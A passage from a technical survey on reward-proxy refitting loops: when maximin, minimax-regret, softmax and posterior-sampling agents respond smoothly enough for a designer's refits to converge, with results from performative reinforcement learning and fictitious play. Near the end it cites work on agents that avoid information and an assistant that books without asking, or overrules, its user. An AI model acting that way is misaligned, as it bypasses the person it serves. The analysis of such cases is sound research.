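Maximin works less well with noisy data. In his lecture slides *Statistical Decision Theory for Treatment Choice*, Manski considers an innovation tested against a treatment with a known success rate. Any rule that responds to the trial will sometimes adopt an innovation that is worse, so the maximin planner keeps the old treatment however well the trial goes. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (Montiel Olea, Qiu and Stoye, 2025) proves a general version of this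 result. Savage had objected to minimax on these grounds, calling it "ultra-pessimistic". The minimax-regret planner does learn from the trial, but its rule is close to a step function. It adopts the innovation if the success rate in the trial is higher than the old treatment's known rate.

Montiel Olea and colleagues prove that infinitely many rules are optimal above the threshold. One rises in a straight line from 0 at x = −ρ to 1 at x = ρ, where ρ solves ρ = u(1 − 2Φ(−ρ/σ)). Any weighted average of this rule and Φ(x/s) is also optimal. With σ = 1, u = 2 and a reading of 1.9, the straight-line rule puts all traffic on A, while Φ(x/s) puts 94 percent there. Montiel Olea and colleagues favor the straight-line rule because it hedges over the narrowest range of readings.

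Both of those rules are Lipschitz, but an optimal rule can hedge and still be discontinuous. Aradillas Fernández and colleagues study planners who have a prior for the measurable effect but none for how far the true effect lies from it. When σ = 1, u = 2, and the prior puts probability 1/2 on each of μ = 1 and μ = −1, one optimal rule gives A a share of 13 percent for any negative reading and 87 percent for any positive one. If the planner works out the worst case after seeing the reading instead of before, the only optimal rule jumps from 25 to 75 percent.

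### Penalizing squared regret

Squaring the regret before averaging it also keeps the response smooth under noise. Suppose an experiment records 100 successes and 99 failures, where a success is worth 1, a failure −1 and the old treatment 0. The step rule gives everyone the new treatment, but it would give it to no one if one of the successes had been a failure. *Treatment Choice with Nonlinear Regret* proposes minimizing the worst average squared regret instead, and its rule gives the new treatment to 54 percent of people in the first case and 46 percent in the second.

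Average squared regret equals the square of the average regret plus the variance of the regret. Squaring therefore penalizes a rule whose success depends heavily on sampling luck. Suppose the true effect is 1 and the reading has standard deviation 1. The step rule then has a 16 percent chance of losing the whole benefit. Under the squared-regret rule, the chance of losing more than 95 percent of it is 1.4 percent, though the average regret rises from 0.16 to 0.21.

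For the two-road problem with noise, Kitagawa and colleagues derive the optimal share as

p = 1/(1 + exp(−2ax/σ)),

where a is a number between 0 and 1.23 that falls as u/σ rises. This is softmax with inverse temperature 2a/σ, and it hedges however small u is. If there is no ambiguity (u = 0), a is 1.23, and the share is the same as that of a posterior sampler whose prior puts probability 1/2 on each of the gaps 1.23σ and −1.23σ.

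| Agent minimizes the worst | Information about the gap | Response p(x) | Steepest slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | exact bounds, x ± u | (x + u)/(2u) | 1/(2u) |
| Average regret | noisy, u at most 1.25σ | step at x = 0 | none (jump) |
| Average regret | noisy, u above 1.25σ | Φ(x/s), among others | 0.40/s |
| Average squared regret | noisy, any u | 1/(1 + exp(−2ax/σ)) | a/(2σ) |

Since a never exceeds 1.23, the squared-regret agent's loop always settles if σ is above 0.62, however large the ambiguity is. When u is much larger than σ, a is close to σ/u and the slope is again about 1/(2u). But if the agent knows the bounds exactly, squaring makes no difference and the jumps with three or more options remain, because the policy with the smallest worst regret also has the smallest worst squared regret.

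### Adding an option the agent does not choose

The oldest philosophical objection to minimax regret is that an option the agent rejects can change its choice among the others. Suppose an agent must pick one option and considers two reward functions possible:

| Option | Reward under R₁ | Reward under R₂ | Worst regret, A and B only | Worst regret, with C added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 2 | 2 | 5 |
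| B | 3 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 0 | 7 | | 6 |

With only A and B available, the agent picks A. Adding C raises the best possible reward under R₂ from 4 to 7, which increases A's worst regret to 5, so the agent switches to B even though nothing about A or B has changed. This violates the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that adding an option should not reverse a preference between two others. Maximin never violates it, as *Choice Structures in Games* (2023) notes, because an option's worst-case reward does not depend on what else is available.

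Herman Chernoff raised the objection in 1954, and the game theorist Ken Binmore later endorsed it. *Minimax decision rules for planning under uncertainty* (2022) shows that any option that is best in at least one scenario can become the minimax-regret choice if someone adds a suitable new option.

Manski replies in *Econometrics For Decision Making* (2019) that Chernoff appealed to intuition and gave no argument for the principle. He also observes that violating it never leads the planner to a dominated choice, meaning one where another option does at least as well in every case and better in some. In the table, B is a reasonable choice whether or not C is available.

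Another reply is that minimax regret satisfies a weaker principle: adding an option that is never strictly the best does not change the choice among the existing ones, because it leaves V*(R) the same for every R. *Dynamically Consistent Statistical Decisions* (2026) includes this principle among its axioms for the criterion. *Maximin Safety* (2015) points out that it rules out the decoy effect, in which a shop makes one product more attractive by displaying a clearly inferior version beside it. Option C is the best choice under R₂, so it is not a decoy, and adding it increases A's regret there.

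These replies defend the criterion as a reasonable way to choose, but a designer still has a practical problem. The new option in the 2022 result has to be the best in some scenario, so the weaker principle does not exclude it. An agent that discovers or imagines such an option can change its behavior even if the proxy and the uncertainty set for the existing options stay the same.

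## Whether smoothed agents meet the convergence condition

A posterior sampler, a maximin agent with an L₂ ball, and a minimax-regret agent with two options all have finite Lipschitz constants. The convergence condition also requires the whole response, from the posted proxy to the resulting data, to have a sensitivity ε below γ/β.

### The sensitivity as a product

A refit changes the agent's beliefs and then its policy, and the Lipschitz constants of these two steps multiply. The step from policy to data adds a third factor:

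ε ≤ L_belief × L_policy × L_data.

The true sensitivity can be smaller, because beliefs and the policy may change fastest at different proxies. For a maximin or minimax-regret agent, the uncertainty set replaces the beliefs. An expected-reward maximizer fails at the middle step because L_policy is infinite wherever two options tie.

For a posterior sampler, every factor has a simple bound. Suppose the proxy is a list of weights on features of behavior, and the agent's posterior for the true weights is normal with standard deviation σ in every direction. If the posterior mean moves w times as far as the proxy, L_belief is 0.40w/σ, measured in total variation distance. L_policy is 1. If no two data points lie more than R apart, moving a share of the probability shifts it by at most R, so L_data is at most R. The loop is then sure to settle if

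0.40wR/σ < γ/β.

In the van example w, R and γ/β are all 1, which gives the familiar threshold of 0.40 for σ. The threshold can be far higher in other settings because γ can be tiny. Reward models usually minimize log loss, and Farina and Perdomo point out that neither log loss nor squared error on features is strongly convex unless the designer adds a penalty, whose weight then serves as γ. With a weight of 0.01 and β = R = 1, σ must exceed 40w. If the agent's prior has standard deviation 1, w must be below about 0.025, so the agent's estimate may move only 2.5 percent as far as the proxy did, and the agent is smooth because it almost ignores the designer.

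Varied data can relax this requirement. The convergence proof needs strong convexity only for the average loss, and data that cover many features provide some of that convexity. But the variety depends on the agent, and an agent that concentrates on a few options produces data with little variety.

The table gives the condition for each smoothed agent on two roads. M measures how much more demanding the setting is than the van example, where M = 1. M doubles if the designer posts gaps twice as large, if the data react twice as strongly, or if γ/β halves.

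| Agent | Steepest slope of p | Loop is sure to settle if |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | k/4 | k < 4/M |
| Posterior sampling | 0.40/σ | σ > 0.40M |
| Maximin, L₂ ball | 1/α | α > M |
| Minimax regret, exact bounds | 1/(2u) | u > M/2 |

No fixed amount of uncertainty is therefore enough for every designer.

Refitting can cycle forever even when the response is linear. Anagnostides and colleagues study a family of problems in which the designer's loss is x²/2 − xz and the data take the single value z = g(x), so refitting replaces the proxy x with g(x). If g(x) = −x, the response has no jumps or corners and its Lipschitz constant is 1, but a loop that starts at 0.3 goes to −0.3, back to 0.3, and so on. With g(x) = −0.9x, the swings would shrink by a tenth each round.

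### What the designer can change

The designer controls some of these factors. For example, the response of the softmax agent with k = 8 has a steepest slope of 2. If 60 percent of each round's data came from a source that the agent doesn't affect, L_data would fall to 40 percent of its value and the slope to 0.8, so the loop would settle. But the proxy would then mostly fit something other than the agent's behavior. Farina and Perdomo mention recent work by Jaewook Lee and Tijana Zrnic on mixed data of this kind.

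The designer could also raise γ by adding a penalty to the fitting loss. Suppose the penalty shrinks θ toward zero, so that each refit divides road A's observed share by 2.5. The slope again falls to 0.8 and the loop settles, but at θ = 0.32, with 81 percent of the vans on road A. Anagnostides and colleagues warn that extra regularization can eliminate the meaningful equilibria, and here it eliminates the even split. A penalty that pulled θ toward 1/2 would have kept the even split, but the designer would need to know that value in advance to choose the penalty.

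### Performative reinforcement learning

Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, extended the theory to learners that act over many steps. A learner deploys a policy with occupancy measure d, and the environment responds with a new reward function r_d and new transition probabilities P_d. The learner then finds the best policy for that environment, deploys it, and repeats. The environment's response must be Lipschitz:

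‖r_d − r_d′‖₂ ≤ ε_r‖d − d′‖₂ and ‖P_d − P_d′‖₂ ≤ ε_p‖d − d′‖₂.

This alone does not make the loop settle, because the learner's best policy can jump. Mandal and colleagues therefore have it maximize

Σ d(s, a)r(s, a) − (λ/2)‖d‖₂²,

where the quadratic penalty favors spreading behavior across states and actions. They prove that retraining converges to a stable point if

λ > 12S^(3/2)(2ε_r + 5Sε_p)/(1 − η)⁴,

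where S is the number of states.

For a small problem with 10 states, a discount factor of 0.9, a reward sensitivity of 0.01 and fixed transitions (ε_p = 0), the threshold for the penalty is about 76,000. With a penalty that large, four actions per state and rewards between 0 and 1, the reward can shift the learner's occupancy measure by less than 0.0001 in Euclidean length, out of a total occupancy of 10. Retraining would converge because the learner barely responds to reward. The accompanying bound on the lost reward is of order S^(3/2)(ε_r + Sε_p)/(1 − η)⁶. Here that is about 316,000 before an unspecified constant, while the most any policy can earn is 10.

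Their experiments needed much less. In a small grid world, a principal steers an actor toward a goal, and followers can override each move for a penalty of 0.05. The penalty is 0.01 or 0.02 for an ordinary step and 0.5 for a hazardous cell, and the reward for reaching the goal is 1. Each follower sees a slightly wrong map, in which every ordinary or hazardous cell has a 30 percent chance of being redrawn at random. The followers' joint policy is a softmax of their average action values, so its inverse temperature sets how sharply they react to the principal. The principal retrains for 1,000 rounds with a discount factor of 0.9.

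With λ = 1, retraining converged when the followers' inverse temperature was 5 and failed when it was 200. At an inverse temperature of 10, it converged only for large enough λ, and faster as λ grew. When the principal took a single gradient step per round instead of reoptimizing fully, retraining converged for small steps and diverged for large ones. When the principal had to learn the followers' response from sampled trajectories, it ended up near the stable point, and closer with more samples.

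These results support the theory's qualitative claim that a sharper response needs more regularization. They also show that a λ tens of thousands of times smaller than 76,000 can be enough, although the settings differ because the followers in the grid world also change the transitions. A penalty of λ = 1 is still substantial. For a state-action pair that takes up a tenth of the learner's discounted time, the marginal penalty per unit of time there equals the reward at the goal.

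In this experiment, the principal plays the designer and the followers play the agent. The principal deploys something, observes the response and refits. The penalty λ adds curvature to the designer's problem, as γ does in the basic theorem, and the followers' inverse temperature determines the sensitivity. The grid world therefore shows what happens when a designer smooths its own updates, but it does not test an agent that is uncertain about its reward.

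With fixed transitions, however, the roles can be swapped. Let the learner be the agent, with a quadratic penalty on its behavior, and let r_d be the proxy that the designer refits to that behavior. The loop is the same, but λ now smooths the agent's behavior, and ε_r measures how strongly the designer's refit responds to it.

The curvature argument from the L₂ ball then gives a much better threshold. The quadratic penalty has curvature λ in every direction, so

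‖d − d′‖₂ ≤ ‖r − r′‖₂/λ,

and the loop converges whenever λ > ε_r. In the example above, this lowers the threshold from 76,000 to 0.01, and a penalty that small costs the agent at most about 0.5 of a possible 10 in reward. The argument breaks down when transitions respond, because the set of possible occupancy measures then changes from round to round. Mandal and colleagues handle that case by working with the dual of the optimization problem, and each conversion between the two problems adds factors of S and 1/(1 − η). Their threshold mostly measures the difficulty of the proof when only the reward changes.

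A later paper, *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanovic, 2025), extends the convergence result to linear Markov decision processes, the main theoretical model for problems with very many states. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (Rank, Triantafyllou and colleagues, 2024) lets each round's environment depend on the previous round's environment as well as on the current policy. This is closer to a developer who continues training from the last model than to one who restarts each round.

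### How the quadratic penalty differs from an L₂ ball

The maximin agent with an L₂ ball has the penalty α‖d‖₂, while this learner has the penalty (λ/2)‖d‖₂². For any single reward function, the two can produce the same policy, because their penalties have the same gradient at d when λ = α/‖d‖₂. When a refit changes ‖d‖₂, matching the same α requires a different λ.

The quadratic penalty also has a worst-case interpretation, in which an adversary can subtract any error e from the reward but has ‖e‖₂²/(2λ) deducted from its gain. The adversary's best choice is e = λd, which gives it a net gain of exactly (λ/2)‖d‖₂². The agent therefore guards against all errors, but less against large ones, whereas with a ball of possible errors it guards fully against those inside the ball and not at all against those outside.

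This difference removes two of the weaknesses found earlier. With the ball, road A's share could rise from half the traffic to all of it when its advantage over 99 equal competitors grew by only 0.015α. With the quadratic penalty, the share rises with the advantage at a constant rate of 0.99/λ until A has all the traffic. The bound ‖r − r′‖₂/λ contains neither the number of options nor the discount factor.

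The safe default also no longer causes a jump in the agent's probability of acting. Suppose doing nothing has reward zero, acting has estimated reward r, and the adversary can alter only the reward for acting. An agent that acts with probability p maximizes pr − λp²/2. Like an expected-reward maximizer, it never acts when r is negative, but its probability of acting rises gradually as r/λ when r is between 0 and λ, and it always acts above that. A designer who wants a robust agent with a known fallback therefore does better to penalize the adversary for large errors than to set a hard limit on them.

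### Stability without smoothness

So far the designer has posted one proxy at a time and hoped the sequence would converge. Above the threshold, a stable point can be hard to find even when one exists. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that a designer who learns about the agent's response only by refitting may need exponentially many refits to find one.

Randomizing over proxies avoids this difficulty. Farina and Perdomo's theorem concerns *no-regret* update rules from online learning. Over T rounds, such a rule's total loss exceeds that of the best single proxy in hindsight by an amount, called the regret, that grows more slowly than T. The regret here is measured in the designer's fitting loss, not the agent's lost reward. If the designer uses one of these rules and then picks one of the T posted proxies uniformly at random, the mixture's average loss on the data it produces exceeds that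 of any fixed proxy by at most the regret divided by T.

The proof places no condition on the agent, because no-regret guarantees hold even if an adversary sees each proxy before choosing the loss for that round. An agent that jumps arbitrarily can't make the losses harder than such an adversary could. Random variation in the sampled data cancels on average.

Plain refitting does have regret. In the van example with an exact maximizer, the proxy alternates between 0 and 1 and is wrong by 1 every time, whereas a constant 1/2 would have had a squared error of only 1/4. Refitting to the pooled data from all rounds does much better. If ties go to road A, the posted values are

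0, 1, 0.5, 0.67, 0.5, 0.6, 0.5, 0.57, ...

and they approach 1/2. For this loss, the bound on the remaining gain from switching to a fixed proxy is (ln T + 1)/T, which is 0.056 after 100 rounds and 0.008 after 1,000. For convex losses without strong convexity, gradient descent gives a bound that shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. The theorem offers one possible reason why pooling worked so well in the iterated RLHF experiments of Wolf and colleagues, although a neural reward model does not have a convex loss.

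The whole fleet of vans still takes road A in one round and road B in the next. A stable mixture removes the designer's reason to keep refitting, but it does not smooth the agent's behavior. Instead, the designer's pooled estimate changes less with each round because it averages over a longer history. A mixture therefore solves the problem if the harm comes from proxies that never settle, but the agent itself still has to be smooth if the harm comes from sudden changes in what it does.

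The guarantee also applies only to a random choice among the posted proxies, so the latest proxy on its own may not be stable. It assumes that the agent responds to the proxy the designer drew. An agent that had to act before learning the draw would respond to the mixture as a whole, which is a different problem. Farina and Perdomo also prove a version in which the data may depend on the entire history of proxies. That version covers a developer who continues training from the previous model, but it guarantees only that no fixed proxy would have done better on the data that appeared.

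A stable proxy is also not necessarily a good one. Farina and Perdomo note that in some worst cases the stable solutions have the highest loss. Mandal and colleagues give a milder example with one state and two actions. If a policy takes action a with probability θ, the reward is 1/2 − cθ for action a and 1/2 + cθ for action b. The only stable policy always takes b and gets a reward of 1/2 per step. A policy that takes a a quarter of the time averages 1/2 + c/8, but it is unstable because b has a higher reward than a once that policy is deployed.

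*Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Chen and Huang, 2025) gives a method for finding the best policy instead of a stable one. The method deploys slightly altered policies, measures how the total reward changes, and moves in the better direction. It provably reaches the best policy for an entropy-regularized objective in polynomial time, but the proof requires that the environment respond smoothly and that the entropy bonus outweigh the response. If the transitions respond too strongly, no weight on the bonus satisfies the second condition. Randomizing over proxies can replace smoothness when the aim is stability, but this guarantee of optimality still depends on smoothness.

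### Mixtures of policies

The result for mixtures carries over only in part when the party that retrains is itself a reinforcement learner. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of stability. A mixture of policies is *locally* stable if no small change to the policy would bring a first-order gain in the environments that the mixture produces. It is *globally* stable if no other policy would do better in those environments. Mandal proves that local stability is always achievable, however abruptly the environment responds, but that global stability sometimes is not.

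The counterexample is a chain of stages that the learner must survive to earn any reward. At each stage it picks one of two actions. In one version of the environment, the first action is safe and the second fails with probability 0.2, and in the other version the reverse is true. The environment always responds with the version in which the deployed policy does worse.

Suppose there are ten stages, and the designer mixes two policies that choose almost evenly at every stage, one leaning slightly toward each action. The two versions then appear equally often, and the learner survives about 35 percent of the time. Changing the choice at a single stage gains as much in one version as it loses in the other, so the mixture is locally stable. But a policy that took the first action at all ten stages would always survive in one version and survive 11 percent of the time in the other, an average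 of 55 percent. The mixture is therefore not globally stable, and Mandal proves that no other mixture is either. Deploying the policy that always takes the first action would not help, because the environment would respond with the version in which it survives 11 percent of the time.

Global stability is approximately achievable if the transitions can vary only a little. If the transition probabilities for every state and action always stay within a total distance ε_P of some fixed reference, Mandal's algorithm limits the possible gain from switching policies to ηε_P/(1 − η)³. With η = 0.9 and ε_P = 0.01, this limit is 9 out of a maximum total reward of 10, so the guarantee is weak. The corresponding lower bound is only 0.011, and it applies to learners with a limited number of sampled trajectories, so the true difficulty could be anywhere in between.

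Both figures are zero when ε_P is zero. If refits change only the reward, mixtures of policies can be globally stable even when the reward responds discontinuously. Fitting a reward model to data is a prediction problem, so Farina and Perdomo's theorem applies directly. The obstacle Mandal found applies to developers who retrain an acting system among people or other systems that change the effects of its actions.

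Mandal's algorithm sets each state's policy to a softmax of the action values summed over all past rounds. As in the pooled refit, the learner therefore changes gradually, even though its environment may change abruptly.

### Several learners at once

When several developers refit in a shared environment, each one's data depend on what the others have deployed. In *The Reflexivity Threshold*, Mahrous and Di Pietro (2026) record these influences in a matrix Γ, whose entry Γᵢⱼ bounds how far developer i's refit moves when developer j's deployment changes by one unit. For a single developer, Γ is the number εβ/γ. They prove that simultaneous refitting converges to a unique stable point if the spectral radius of Γ (its long-run growth factor under repeated multiplication) is below 1.

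Mild individual responses can combine to make the loop unstable. Suppose each learner's refit moves by −0.3 times the sum of all deployments, including its own. The spectral radius is then 0.3 times the number of learners. It is 0.9 with three learners, so the loop settles, but 1.2 with four, so the swings grow by a fifth each round, even though each learner alone would settle quickly.

Convergence depends on the pattern of influence as well as its strength. If the learners form a ring and each affects only the next, with strength 0.8, the spectral radius is 0.8 however many learners there are. An earlier condition from Adhyyan Narang and colleagues combined all the influences into one number, which for this ring is 0.8 times the square root of the number of learners, so it can't establish convergence even for two learners. Even when the spectral radius is below 1, a disturbance can grow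 as it passes between learners before it dies out.

For spectral radii ρ above 1, Mahrous and Di Pietro construct noisy systems in which every learning rule's losses grow in proportion to time for about 1/(2(ρ − 1)) rounds, or 50 rounds at ρ = 1.01. These systems have two possible stable points far apart, and enough noise that the learners cannot quickly tell which is right. These examples show that no general guarantee extends above 1, though they don't show that every system above 1 fails. Γ would also be hard to estimate for real systems, since each entry describes how one developer's refit would have changed if another had deployed something else.

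Mixtures also help when several learners interact. Farina and Perdomo prove that if every learner uses a no-regret rule, a random draw from their joint history is stable for all of them, no matter how many there are or how strongly they interact. Without further conditions, Mandal obtains only local stability for learners that act over many steps. Even in a fixed environment, a second player can recreate the survival chain by choosing which action is safe.

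### A designer who doubts its model of the agent

Designers can also use robust optimization. A designer might predict how the agent will respond to each possible proxy and post the one with the best predicted outcome, instead of refitting repeatedly. *Distributionally Robust Performative Prediction* (Xue and Sun, 2024) considers a designer whose predictions D(θ) may be wrong. The designer assumes that the true distribution lies within a KL divergence ρ of D(θ) and chooses the θ with the lowest worst-case loss.

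In one of their examples, the loss is θz, and the designer predicts normal data with mean f(θ) and standard deviation σ. The worst-case loss is then

θf(θ) + σ√(2ρ)|θ|,

so doubt about the agent acts as a penalty on large values of θ. If f(θ) = 1 + θ and σ = 1, a designer with no doubts posts θ = −0.5. With ρ = 0.08 it posts −0.3, and once ρ reaches 0.5 it posts zero. The robust choice lowers the worst-case loss by 0.04 at ρ = 0.08.

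This method aims for the best proxy and does not address whether refitting converges. Xue and Sun cite earlier work that combined robustness with repeated refitting and proved convergence under conditions much like those for plain refitting. A designer's caution about the data therefore does not make up for an agent that responds too sharply.

A sharp agent also weakens the protection. A KL ball can only reweight outcomes that have positive probability under the prediction. If the designer predicts that an exact maximizer will send every van down road A, a ball of any radius contains only that prediction, so it offers no protection if the vans all take road B. For a softmax agent with k = 8 and a gap of 1/2, the designer predicts that 98 percent of the vans will take A, and the ball needs a radius of 3.9 to include 98 percent on B. With k = 2, the designer predicts 73 percent on A, and a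 radius of 0.46 is enough to include 73 percent on B.

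## What changes as the agent grows more capable

The thresholds in the last section depend on k, σ, α and u, any of which may change as an agent improves. A more capable agent may control larger outcomes, choose among more options, or have better evidence about the reward, and a rule that stays smooth under one of these changes can stop being smooth under another.

### Larger stakes

Suppose each of the agent's choices sends s vans down a road instead of one. The reward at stake is then s times as large. If the agent's estimate of the designer's gain per van had a standard deviation of σ, its estimate of the total has a standard deviation of sσ. A posterior sampler takes road A with probability

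Φ(sx/(sσ)) = Φ(x/σ),

where x is still the estimated gap per van. The s cancels. It also cancels in the minimax-regret share, (sx + su)/(2su), and for a maximin agent with an L₂ ball, because its reward and its penalty both grow by s.

If the stakes grow by a factor of s, a softmax agent with a fixed inverse temperature k takes A with probability 1/(1 + e^(−ksx)), so its response becomes s times as steep. With k = 2 the van loop settles, but if the stakes quadruple, the agent behaves like one with k = 8 and A's share alternates between 0.02 and 0.98. In Brekelmans and colleagues' reading of softmax, a fixed k corresponds to an uncertainty set of fixed size, so the agent guards against the same absolute errors even as the rewards grow. The quadratic penalty has the same weakness, since on two roads it gives p = 1/2 + sx/(2λ), which also steepens with s.

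A designer can correct either rule by dividing k by s or multiplying λ by s, but has to know s and keep adjusting for it. An agent that is uncertain what outcomes are worth needs no such correction, because its power can grow a millionfold without making its choices any sharper. This is the strongest argument for reward uncertainty as a source of smoothness.

The cancellation occurs only if all the vans share the same error, such as a misunderstanding of what the designer values. If the agent is unsure about each van's cargo separately, the errors partly average out and the total uncertainty grows only in proportion to √s. With σ = 0.8 and 100 vans per choice, the uncertainty per van falls to 0.08, and the steepest slope of p rises from 0.5 to 5.

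Even with a shared error, the same shift in policy now moves outcomes s times as far. Suppose crowding depends on the number of vans. The designer records q, the average number of vans on road A per choice, and posts a gap per van of s/2 − q. The next value of q is sΦ((s/2 − q)/σ), whose steepest slope is 0.40s/σ. With σ = 0.8, that slope is 0.5 for s = 1 and 2 for s = 4. At s = 4, the loop swings between about 1 and 99 percent of the vans on road A. In the product bound, L_policy is unchanged and L_data is s times as large.

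A softmax agent's slope is s²k/4, which includes both factors of s, so reward uncertainty removes one and leaves the other. The designer could remove the second by posting gaps s times smaller. But if the harm from crowding really does depend on the number of vans, that proxy understates it.

### More options

The bound for posterior sampling holds for any number of options. Suppose an agent chooses among 100 roads, its errors about them are independent with standard deviation σ, and a refit raises the estimate for road A alone. The refit must raise that estimate by at least 1.35σ to move half of the agent's choices, and the same would be true with a million roads. For the maximin agent with an L₂ ball and 99 equal competitors, a change of 0.015α was enough, and its general bound worsens in proportion to the number of state-action pairs. A minimax-regret agent can jump with as few as three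 options.

The number of options still affects how sharply a posterior sampler's choice probabilities can change when a refit changes many estimates at once, and no smooth rule can avoid this entirely. *Optimal Approximation -- Smoothness Tradeoffs for Soft-Max Functions* (2020) considers rules that turn m estimated rewards into choice probabilities. If a rule's average reward is always within δ of the highest estimate, its Lipschitz constant must be at least of order ln(m)/δ, with the change in rewards measured by the largest change to any one option's estimate.

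A logarithm grows slowly, which matters a great deal for language models. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷⁰ possible 100-token answers. A bound proportional to that number is useless, but the number's natural logarithm is only about 1,080.

### Replacing old evidence or adding to it

Better evidence narrows the posterior, which makes a posterior sampler more decisive. It can also make each new proxy less influential. Which effect is larger depends on how the agent uses the earlier proxies.

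Take a standard normal prior for the true option gap, and let each observation of the gap have normal noise with variance 1. After n observations the posterior variance is 1/(n + 1). Suppose first that the latest proxy replaces all earlier ones and counts as n observations with average x. The posterior mean is then nx/(n + 1), so

p(x) = Φ(nx/√(n + 1)), with steepest slope n/√(2π(n + 1)).

Suppose the proxies accumulate and each counts as one observation. A change in the newest proxy moves the posterior mean by only 1/(n + 1) as much, so p moves by at most 1/√(2π(n + 1)) per unit of that change.

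| Observations n | Effect of the latest proxy if it replaces the others | Effect of the latest proxy if they accumulate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| 7 | 0.99 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 1.06 | 0.13 |
| 100 | 3.97 | 0.04 |

With replacement, the slope passes 1 between n = 7 and n = 8, and convergence is no longer guaranteed. An agent that understands each new proxy very well comes close to maximizing it exactly. With accumulation, more evidence makes the agent less sensitive to any one proxy.

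Ou, Avella Medina and Cummings (2024), in *Thompson Sampling Itself is Differentially Private*, study posterior sampling with the same prior and noise, and consider two ways to make it more private: observing every option a fixed number of times before starting, and multiplying the sampling variance by a constant c. The second would also help an agent that replaces its evidence, because it divides the slope by √c. At n = 100, the slope falls below 1 once c exceeds about 16, but the agent then acts as if it knew much less than it does.

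The difference is easy to see in the van loop. Suppose each round's proxy counts as 100 observations and the loop starts with 20 percent of the vans on road A. If each proxy replaces the last, A's share soon alternates between almost 0 and almost 1. If the proxies accumulate, the shares run

0.20, 1.00, 0.08, 0.90, 0.19, 0.73, 0.35, 0.58, ...

and approach 1/2. The early swings are large because the first few proxies still carry a lot of weight.

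Accumulation responds slowly if the designer's goal changes, because after 100 rounds the newest proxy has only 1 percent of the weight. A compromise is to discount old evidence by a constant factor each round. *Adaptive Forgetting Factor Fictitious Play* (2011) describes this approach for players who face changing opponents. In the van loop with 100 observations per round, keeping 80 percent of the old weight each round is just enough for convergence, while keeping half is too little.

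Designers face the same choice with their own data. Wolf and colleagues collected preferences on 1,000 instructions in each round of their experiments, so by the fourth round the newest data made up a quarter of the pooled set. They also tried sampling from all rounds while holding the dataset's size constant. This kept the compute needed to train the reward model from growing, but it gave the worst results when each round continued from the previous policy.

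Khorsandi and colleagues found in a simulation of credit scoring that fitting to two rounds of data instead of one nearly halved the shift in loss that each deployment caused, especially early on. Longer windows helped further, with diminishing returns. They also proved that for some problems no weighting of past rounds can make the error shrink faster than (εβ/(2γ))ᵗ. The van loop gains more than this from accumulation because its refits swing back and forth around a single value, so their errors cancel.

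### Smoothed fictitious play

An agent that accumulates proxies and samples from its posterior is close to a player in smoothed fictitious play, the version of fictitious play with random payoffs. With each round, the opponent's newest move has less weight in the player's beliefs, just as each new proxy has less weight in the agent's.

*On the Global Convergence of Stochastic Fictitious Play in Stochastic Games* (Sayin, 2022) analyzes a version in which the randomness stays fixed. A posterior sampler's randomness shrinks as evidence accumulates, and after n rounds it takes road A with probability close to Φ(√n·x̄), where x̄ is the average posted gap. Near a tie, this is about as steep as softmax with inverse temperature 1.6√n. The lectures in *Complexity Theory, Game Theory, and Economics* (2018) recommend nearly the same schedule for smoothed fictitious play, with an inverse temperature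 that grows with the square root of the number of rounds, because it is often the best choice for proving convergence. The agent becomes √n times as sharp, but each new proxy moves the average only 1/n as far, so the proxy's effect still shrinks.

Without smoothing, the long-run frequencies of a player's moves can converge while the moves keep switching, as happened with the fleet when the designer pooled its data. *Stochastic Stability of a Recency Weighted Sampling Dynamic* (2020) notes that actual play can also converge when smoothing is added.

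A refitting loop can cycle forever instead of converging, as fictitious play does in a game with three actions per player that Lloyd Shapley found in 1964. Suppose three roads, A, B and C, are arranged in a circle, and the designer sets the reward for each road to the share of traffic on the road before it minus twice the share on the road after it. When all the traffic is on A, the rewards are 0 for A, 1 for B and −2 for C. An exact maximizer that averages all past proxies moves from A to B to C and back to A, eventually staying on each road until the total number of rounds has doubled. A posterior sampler approaches the same cycle as its evidence accumulates and its choices become sharper. The loop never settles, even though the effect of each new proxy shrinks toward zero, and a designer who watched it for a few hundred rounds could easily think it had settled.

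Biggar and Papadimitriou (2026) prove in *Computing stable limit cycles of learning in games* that such cycles do not depend on the abruptness of fictitious play. A cycle of moves is stable under fictitious play exactly when it is stable under the replicator dynamic, a smooth process in which each player applies softmax to its accumulated payoffs. Cycles are not always harmful, and in one well-known game the players earn much more on the cycle than at the equilibrium. Smoothed fictitious play does converge in several classes of games, including zero-sum games. The van loop resembles a zero-sum game because the designer always pushes back against whichever road the agent favors.

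### Would the agent end its own uncertainty?

So far we have assumed a fixed amount of evidence, but a capable agent may be able to collect more. I. J. Good proved in 1967 that looking at free evidence before choosing never lowers the utility an agent expects, provided the agent expects to maximize expected utility and is certain to update by Bayes' rule. The agent can always ignore what it learns, and sometimes the evidence leads it to a better choice.

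*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) describes several kinds of agents that sometimes prefer to avoid free evidence because it might mislead them. These include agents that give extra weight to bad outcomes, agents that have a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and agents that doubt their own ability to update correctly. Neth considers such doubt likely in advanced systems because exact Bayesian updating is computationally intractable. Robust agents may therefore be less eager to learn than Bayesian ones, but designers could hardly rely on this to keep an agent uncertain.

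Diminishing returns limit the search for evidence more reliably. In one of Neth's examples, an assistant is considering an expensive hotel for its user, Alice, and thinks that its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking at once is worth 40 on average. Proposing the hotel and doing whatever Alice says is worth 40.5, because the assistant is already 90 percent sure that she would approve. If her answer misstates her preference more than about 1.2 percent of the time, the assistant does better to book without asking. (Hearing her answer and remaining free to overrule it would still do no harm.)

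The same logic determines how much evidence an agent would buy. With the standard normal prior above, n observations raise a posterior sampler's expected reward by 0.40n/(n + 1) per unit of stakes. Eight observations already give 89 percent of the value of perfect information. If the stakes are s and each observation costs c, the gain net of cost is highest when

n + 1 = √(0.40s/c).

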